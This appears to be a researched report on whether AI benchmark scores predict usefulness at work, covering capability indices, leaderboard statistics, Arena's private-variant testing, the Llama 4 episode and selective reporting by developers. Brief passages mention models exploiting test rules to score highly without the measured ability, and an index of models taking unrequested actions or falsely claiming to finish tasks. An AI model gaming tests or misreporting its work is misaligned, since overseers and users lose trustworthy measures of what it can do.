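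The 180% figure averages each programmer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. It does not mean that the group's total commits rose by 180%. The effects were largest among the least active programmers. Agents that work alongside a programmer, for example, raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active. Some of the measured rise may also come from people adopting a tool just as they start a busy period. As a check, the researchers looked at Docker, a coding tool without AI, and found a lasting rise in commits of 23% after adoption, much less than for AI agents.

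Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months has not. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data do not cover software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

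### The test, the user or the organization

When a model with high scores makes little difference at work, the benchmark may have overstated its ability, or it may have been accurate but people used the model badly or another stage of the work held them up. For example, releases could rise by only 30% even if the model writes excellent code, because the team can't review it fast enough.

Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing the model alone on the same tasks. In the medical trial, the models nearly always recognised a relevant condition when they had all the facts. Their exam scores therefore reflected their medical knowledge but were not a reliable sign that the public would get good advice from them. On 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%.

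Whether the users are to blame for that gap is debatable. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask about them. Bean and colleagues expect medical chatbots to need the same skill. If they do, failing to ask is a weakness in the model, and an exam that supplies all the facts doesn't test for it.

Adding a conversation to the test may not fix this. When the researchers repeated the trial with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also not generally the ones in which real people failed to name a relevant condition.

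METR's first trial is harder to interpret because the models did not also attempt all the issues alone. Part of the explanation may be that SWE-bench's tests are too lenient, since project maintainers later rejected many patches that had passed its grader. But the participants knew their own projects deeply, which would have limited the benefit of AI even if the coding scores had been accurate.

To check whether benchmarks at least rank models correctly for use at work, researchers would have to give similar people different models and see whether those with the higher-scoring model get more done. METR's two trials can't be used for this comparison because the tools, projects and pay changed along with the models.

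Field studies offer tentative and conflicting evidence on whether newer models bring programmers larger gains. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits was fairly stable under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. A study of programmers at one company, by He and colleagues, found no clear additional gain for AI users over non-users after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. However, by the release of Opus 4.6, only 36 programmers in the comparison were still working without AI, and the company's records did not show which model anyone had used.

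## Statistics across many models: what scores do predict

Trials with people can compare only a few models at a time, but developers and independent testers have published benchmark results for hundreds. Researchers can use these results to check whether a model's score on one test predicts its scores on others. It usually does, which is the best evidence that benchmarks measure something broader than skill at their own questions.

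### Scores that rise together

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen varied benchmarks on which the model had the best score. This would be very unlikely if the tests measured unrelated abilities. Epoch AI measured how similarly benchmarks rank models, using rank correlations, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The median correlation was 0.73 for pairs drawn from a set of fewer than 20 benchmarks. It was 0.79 when both tests came from the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 when they came from different categories.

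Psychologists long ago found that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated, and Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor that he called g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 language models like people taking a battery of 14 tests and found strong positive correlations among their scores too.

Factor analysis estimates how many underlying abilities are needed to explain a set of scores. Suppose a researcher has the scores of 100 models on ten tests, 1,000 scores in all. The researcher gives each model one number for its general level, and each test one number for how strongly its scores depend on that level. Multiplying the two predicts how far the model's score lies above or below the test's average. If these 110 numbers reproduce the 1,000 scores closely, one factor describes the data well. If they don't, the researcher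 adds a second factor to account for the remaining differences.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a closely related method, principal component analysis, to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covered 39 benchmarks at the time. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, and here that sum captured about half of the variation between models. The large weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the results look more uniform than they are.

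A second, much weaker component had high weights for office tasks and operating a computer, and negative weights for video, images and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, and the remaining ones were no larger than random data would produce.

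### Why one factor explains so much

Epoch AI offers two explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce much the same scores.

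The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters to a firm that wants to use a model for an unusual job, such as checking customs forms. In the deep world, a model with a higher benchmark score will probably be better at the job, even if nobody trained it to do that. In the contingent world, the model may not improve at the job until a developer collects the right training data.

Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other agentic tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one general ability determined performance on every task. A better check would be to give models an unfamiliar kind of test and see whether the scores follow the general factor.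 But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tests are unfamiliar.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of rating what test questions demand, contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another 2023 study that found only one. The number depends partly on which tests and models are analysed.

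### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses the ECI to compare models that may never have taken the same test. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, C, and on the benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, s:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The table shows what two invented tests would give if both had a slope of 0.2:

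| Model's capability | Easier test (difficulty 130) | Harder test (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easier test clearly separates the first two models but hardly separates the last two. The harder test separates all three, so it can extend the scale after the easier test saturates. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best match the known scores. If one model has taken tests 1 and 2 and another has taken tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 place them on the same scale.

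Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. A model's score can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has tested that model again. Some scores come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, so Epoch AI adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for models that developers have trained to do well on the tests. It suspects that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, and that the index therefore overstates how close those models are to the leaders.

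The ECI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which summarizes the method behind the ECI, reports that single benchmarks typically accounted for 62% of the variation in time horizons, less than the combined score did. Some single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but each of those had at most 13 models in common with METR's data.

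### Predicting scores on another test

If benchmarks measure broader abilities, a model's results on some tests should help predict its result on a test left out of the analysis. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tested this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard of open models. Each model had scores on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, including tracking shuffled objects, naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, and spotting sarcasm.

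In the thesis, Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" that combines two older methods. Scaling laws predict a language model's performance from its size, meaning its number of adjustable values. Factor analysis infers abilities from test scores alone. Kearns let size influence several underlying abilities, which in turn influenced the test scores, and allowed for measurement error.

For each of the 19 puzzle sets, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then learned how scores on the remaining set depended on those abilities, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The errors below are averages over all 19 sets on a transformed scale, and lower is better.

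| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Model size only | 3.561 |
| Principal components of the other scores | 1.473 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |

Both methods that used other test scores had less than half the error of the method that used only size. This is good evidence that the tests share information about the models that size does not capture. The evidence that the structured model predicts better than principal components is weaker. The structured model had lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from one set, on reasoning about sequences of events.

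Kearns argues that the general factor others had found mostly reflects model size. In his data, an ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, and size accounted for 47% of its variation. When he removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains a good part of the correlation, but a substantial correlation remains.

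These predictions extend only to similar tests. All 19 sets come from one benchmark, many share a multiple-choice format, and Kearns describes the puzzles as contrived. He also used most of the results on each left-out set to make his predictions, so he did not forecast scores on a test that no model had taken. Using puzzle scores to forecast how well a model will draft contracts would be much harder.

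### What one number hides

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the result down by field. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, which means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 170 would. In software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so a software company that chose between them by the general index would have picked the model with the lower software score.

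The contrast resembles Claudiness, which Epoch AI had found in much older models from the same two companies. The contrast also appeared with Astra's successor on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering.

Even the overall order depends on which tests go into an index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives both models 53 on the firm's own index. A model can also do far better on one type of work than its general score suggests. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 67% on a benchmark of business workflows and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), although Sol was about five points ahead on the ECI.

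### Why tests track progress better than they separate rivals

High correlations between benchmarks come partly from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task. METR's time horizons, for example, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and nearly any test would rank those two correctly. But a buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other.

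Statisticians call the resulting drop in correlation range restriction. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of a narrower group as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation to expect within the narrower group is:

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If two tests have a correlation of 0.90 across all models, and the leading models are a quarter as spread out as the whole group, then the correlation among the leading models is r′ = 0.225 ÷ √(0.19 + 0.0506), or about 0.46.

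The correlation drops so much because the scatter stays the same when the differences between models shrink. A correlation of 0.90 means that one test accounts for 0.90², or 81%, of the variation in the other, and the remaining 19% is scatter. When the spread between models shrinks to a quarter, the variation that the first test accounts for shrinks to a sixteenth, from 81 parts to about 5, while the scatter stays at 19 parts. The first test now accounts for 5 parts out of 24, or 21%, so the correlation is the square root of 0.21, or 0.46.

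The spread among leading models may be less than a quarter of the full spread. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the ECI scores of more than 200 models have a standard deviation of about 21 points. The eight developers with the highest-scoring models include Anthropic, whose best model scored 162.5, and Meta, whose best scored 155.2. The standard deviation among those eight developers' best models is only about 2.8 points, or 13% of the full spread. At that ratio, a correlation of 0.90 would fall to about 0.27. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level, which benchmark scores only roughly follow.

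The uncertainty in the index has the same consequence. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 158.7 to 164.4. These overlap, so the data don't clearly separate the two models. GPT-4's interval, from 120.8 to 130.1, is far below both. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress. The gap between GPT-4 and the models of 2026 is more than ten times the typical gap between neighbouring models.

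The index is useful for tracking progress over years because the full gap, from GPT-4 to Fable 5, is about 36 points. A firm choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 would learn more by trying both on its own tasks than from the index.

### A rank correlation with paid work

Benchmark scores can predict each other well but predict performance at work badly, because benchmarks share features that most jobs lack, such as complete instructions and a fixed answer. The Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators judge freelance projects, allows a small check of this. Of the six models below, three are from the index's first results in 2025, and the Center for AI Safety added the other three in mid-2026.

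Of the three newer models, Fable 5 completed the most projects and GPT-5.5 the fewest. Among the older models, Tech Brew (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned $1,280 from the projects and GPT-5 $1,180. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, completing 0.8% of projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*).

| Model | ECI | Rank on ECI | Rank on freelance work | Squared difference |
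|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for n models is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ [n(n² − 1)], which gives 1 − 24 ÷ 210, or 0.89.

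With only six models, 0.89 is the lowest value that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One more small disagreement in the order would lower it to 0.83, below that threshold. Part of the newer models' advantage also comes from their better harness.

Most of the agreement comes from the gap between generations, since every model from 2026 beats every model from 2025 on both measures. Within each group of three, the correlation is 0.5, and a random ordering of three models would produce a correlation at least that high half the time. In each group, a Claude model did better at freelance work than a GPT model with a higher ECI. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 was $100, less than the price of an average project.

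Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work support the same conclusion. In the results Hong and colleagues published, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%, although Astra scores higher on the ECI. Neither a tie between two models nor a table of six models is enough to show how well the index would predict which of two models with similar scores does better on real work.

### Progress from imperfect tests

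The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress despite their flaws. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

ImageNet's history shows how both halves of that view can be true. In 2012 a neural network with eight layers beat every other program on the test by a wide margin, and researchers turned to deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. The rebuilt version of the test later showed that the scores were too high but the ranking held, so anyone who had followed the ranking would have worked on the right methods.

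In the earlier account of general and test-specific skill, unequal training for a test can reverse a ranking. A tester could reduce this effect by giving every model the same training for the test before scoring them. The models' test-specific skill would then be closer to equal, and their rankings on different tests should agree more.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, rising scores came before real discoveries. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Claude Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6, a model about two months older. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, so solving one is much stronger evidence of ability than another high score.

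The olympiad scores were an early sign of a real ability, and those discoveries would have surprised anyone who had dismissed the scores as memorised answers or contest training. But the scores could not be used to predict which problems models would solve, or when. A list of solved problems also leaves out how many others the models tried and failed to solve.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because its research problems resemble test questions more than most jobs do. A conjecture has a precise statement, and a mathematician or a computer can check a proposed proof step by step. Developers can use the same kind of checking to train models. A research manager has no comparable way to check whether an experiment addresses the right question. When Epoch AI gave Astra experimental research to do, the model mistook a fault in its own experiment for a finding, despite its record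 mathematics score.

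## Competition for leaderboard rank

Leading models often score so close together that a small gain can move one up several places in a ranking. A higher rank brings publicity, and developers have put effort into achieving it.

### Who pays attention to rank

The most prominent public ranking is Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena. Its rankings influence funding, product launches and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Some outlets report changes in rank as news. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese technology site IT之家 headlined its weekly report on Arena's rankings with the model Kimi K3 entering the overall top ten.

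Some evidence suggests that buyers care too. Since September 2025, Arena has sold detailed evaluations to developers and to companies that use their models. Felicis, a venture capital firm, writes that companies rely on outside evaluation to guide "high-stakes deployments", but it has invested in Arena and gains if others believe this. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that its sales had passed $100 million a year by June 2026. He did not say how much of that came from companies choosing a model and how much from developers improving one.

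Paying for a detailed evaluation is also different from trusting a public rank. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that businesses are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their needs. There is therefore stronger evidence that buyers consult evaluations than that they pick whichever model ranks first.

### How votes become a rating

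A visitor to Arena types a request and gets two answers without the models' names. After the visitor votes, the site reveals which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names.

Arena can't simply rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, π. The probability that model i beats model j is:

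P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. A should beat B in 6 out of 9 votes, and B should beat C in 3 out of 4. A should also beat C in 6 out of 7, even if no one has voted on that pair. A computer estimates the strengths by finding the values that best fit the votes.

LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes how Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings. On a chess scale, a model should win about 64% of votes against a rival it leads by 100 points, and about 51% against one it leads by 10.

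Visitors keep writing new requests, so a developer can't prepare for Arena by memorising answers. But a vote records which answer someone liked, and the voter may not know which was correct. The requests also differ from those of a typical business. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The Decoder quotes a user who found Claude 3.5 one of the strongest models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on Arena than some small models with "little to no real-world knowledge". That is one person's impression, but it shows how a model could please voters without being the most useful.

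### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed criticism of Arena. Several of them, including the two lead authors, work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. Others work at universities and a non-profit institute. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected 5,800 match-ups from the site in early 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under code names.

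Meta tested 27 private variants before launching its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. A developer could see the scores of all its variants, publish one and keep the others secret.

LMArena denies any favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine models before release since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's researchers say they didn't learn that others were testing several variants at once until November 2024, when they asked why one of their own models appeared in so few votes. A policy open to every developer could still have mostly benefited those that knew about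 it and had many variants to test.

Developers also get data from Arena. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt visitors send to it, but if a third party hosts the model, the company may get only a fifth of the data, and only on request. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in 34% of all match-ups. The highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

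The dispute over how much data goes to open models is mostly about the definition of "open". LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% and gives 40.9% instead, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues put those at 8.9% and models with downloadable weights at another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

### What the data are worth

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from such data by training three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also gave the copies Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), the older multiple-choice test of knowledge.

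| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. But MMLU is a poor test of that conclusion, because a model can get much better at answering people's requests without learning new facts. Testing on requests from people with no connection to Arena would have been a better check.

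LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes, but that correlation may not hold for a model that has trained on similar requests. A smaller advantage on the real leaderboard is still plausible, because 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

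Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Visitors' requests change over time, and the share in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% in less than two years. A retired model keeps a rating based on the old mix of requests. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

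### Picking the best of many variants

Testing many variants can raise a published score even if all of them are equally good. Each variant's rating is partly luck, because it depends on who voted and what they asked. If a developer publishes only the highest rating, luck will usually have raised it.

The size of this effect depends on the standard error, which measures how much a rating varies by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants scores on average 1.54 standard errors too high. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6.3 points on Arena's scale. The last column below uses that figure.

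| Variants tested | Expected inflation, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

LMArena's own estimate is similar, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly ten times what chance would produce after 3,000 votes.

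A gain of 10 points can still change a model's rank. Cohere secretly submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly says this difference is within the normal margin of error, but a developer that submits several copies can take advantage of that margin by publishing the highest rating.

New votes gradually remove this inflation. If 27 equally capable variants each collect 3,000 votes and the developer publishes the highest scorer, its score starts about 13 points too high. Another 3,000 votes after release would halve the error if Arena counted old and new votes together.

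Real variants differ in quality, however, so part of the gain may be genuine. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds a standard error of 6.3. The observed ratings then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 6.3²), or about 11.8. On average, the highest-rated of 27 variants will appear about 24 points above the mean, with about 17 of those points real and 7 due to luck.

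Cohere also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. The gap is somewhat larger than chance usually produces, so one variant was probably better at pleasing voters. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer the higher-scoring variant for its accuracy or reasoning. If they prefer it for its friendly tone, the extra points reflect skill specific to this test, and new votes will not remove them because new voters will like the tone too.

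### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 for anyone to download. Maverick quickly reached second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (The Verge, *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, 2025). But the ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one people could download (*Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*).

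Meta labelled the leaderboard entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". It told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, but Meta didn't state in the label that the tested model was different from the downloadable one (heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12, according to The Decoder. Luck in the voting is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. Voters apparently preferred the experimental version, but developers could learn little from the result about the model they could use.

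Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 that the Epoch Capabilities Index covered at the time, so it was not especially weak. Arena's ranking was odd in other ways too, with the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

As he was leaving Meta to start his own firm, chief AI scientist Yann LeCun told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reports. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, had earlier denied that the company trained Llama 4 on the tests. Both statements could be true, because a company can pick a different version for each test without training any of them on the questions.

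The episode also shows why a developer's staff may worry about such results. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" (Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*).

### New rules and a new business

Arena has since changed its rules. In May 2025 LMArena began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The label stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released, but sets no fixed number of votes for removing it.

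The current rules also cover what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a score at launch for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the public version differs.

Singh and colleagues had asked for broader changes, and Arena has adopted only some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
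|---|---|
| Publish the results of all private tests | Only the developer sees them |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| List every retired model | A public list of models retired from match-ups |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |

A developer can still test 27 variants and publish only one. The part of its advantage that comes from luck should shrink as new votes arrive, but the developer keeps whatever it learned about voters' tastes.

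Arena has become a large business. It sells developers and other companies detailed analyses based on visitors' feedback, and charges by usage (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

Arena thus earns money from companies whose products it ranks. Nothing in its published rules suggests that a customer can buy a higher rating, and outsiders can check the ratings if they have the votes. In 2025 LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its current policy Arena says only that it releases "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". The paid analyses could help customers learn what voters like, which would add to the unequal access that Singh and colleagues described.

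### Competition in 2026

Developers now compete for first place more often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. Scores on new tests also rise quickly, as they did on SWE-Bench Pro.

IT之家 reports that in 2026 developers found their models could get high benchmark scores by exploiting the rules, without having the ability the tests were supposed to measure. The report gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the problem has grown or developers have become better at noticing it.

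Competition has also spread to other kinds of tests. Arena now ranks AI agents on longer tasks, and in October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

These rankings also have grading problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that one measure of agents' reliability counted correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced the measure's simple rules with an AI judge, which may be more accurate, but developers can now tune their agents to score well with that judge.

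### How rivals and users correct a ranking

Competition gives rivals and users a reason to check developers' claims. In the Llama 4 case, outsiders noticed within days that the downloadable model differed from the version on the leaderboard, and within about a week the downloadable model had its own, much lower rank. Meta could not prevent the comparison because anyone could download the model.

A poor model is also unlikely to keep a high rank for long. New votes gradually lower scores that were high by luck, other testers publish their own results, and developers soon release stronger models. A buyer can avoid many of these errors by waiting a few weeks after a launch and checking several rankings.

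This kind of scrutiny works less well when the important information is private. Cohere's researchers had to collect data for months to estimate how many variants other developers were testing. They counted 27 variants from Meta, but they never saw the scores Meta chose not to publish.

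## Developers grading their own models

On Arena, a developer can choose which variant of a model to publish, but visitors grade it. In its own announcements, a developer also chooses the tests, the harness, the settings, the rival models to compare against, and which results to leave out. Any of these choices can make a model look better even if every reported number is accurate.

### Which tests to show

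OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) opens with a table of nine tests, and an OpenAI model has the highest score on every one. Longer tables further down the page have 24 rows that include a score for a model from Anthropic or Google. A rival leads on eight of those rows, none of which are in the first table. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

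One of the nine was "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a coding test that OpenAI has not released. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. The announcement describes it in one line as a test of long coding tasks that take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the grading method. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that OpenAI compares the model only with its predecessor on this test. Without the number of tasks, outsiders can't tell whether the improvement is more than luck. If there were 100 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, roughly the size of the gain.

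Other companies do the same. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists a private test from Cursor, the maker of the code editor, and an internal coding evaluation that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.7. Here too, Anthropic compared the model only with its own previous one.

Developers have good reason to keep a test private, since models can't then train on it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI noted that past exposure might have affected the result and added its own version with no historical vulnerabilities. Astra scored only 39% on that version, according to OpenAI's tables. The internal test was probably the better measure, and it produced the less flattering result. Outsiders still have to take it on trust, but they wouldn't have to if an independent body wrote the questions and kept them secret.

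### Which harness to use

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's third set of puzzles, shows how much the harness can matter. A model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and must work out the rules and goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with how many people needed in the same games.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the reasoning, and instead of dropping old material it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score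 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize has since run OpenAI's models with both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter". According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets any model carry forward notes it selects, while the adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. The scores for GPT-6.2 Astra come from an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

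| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
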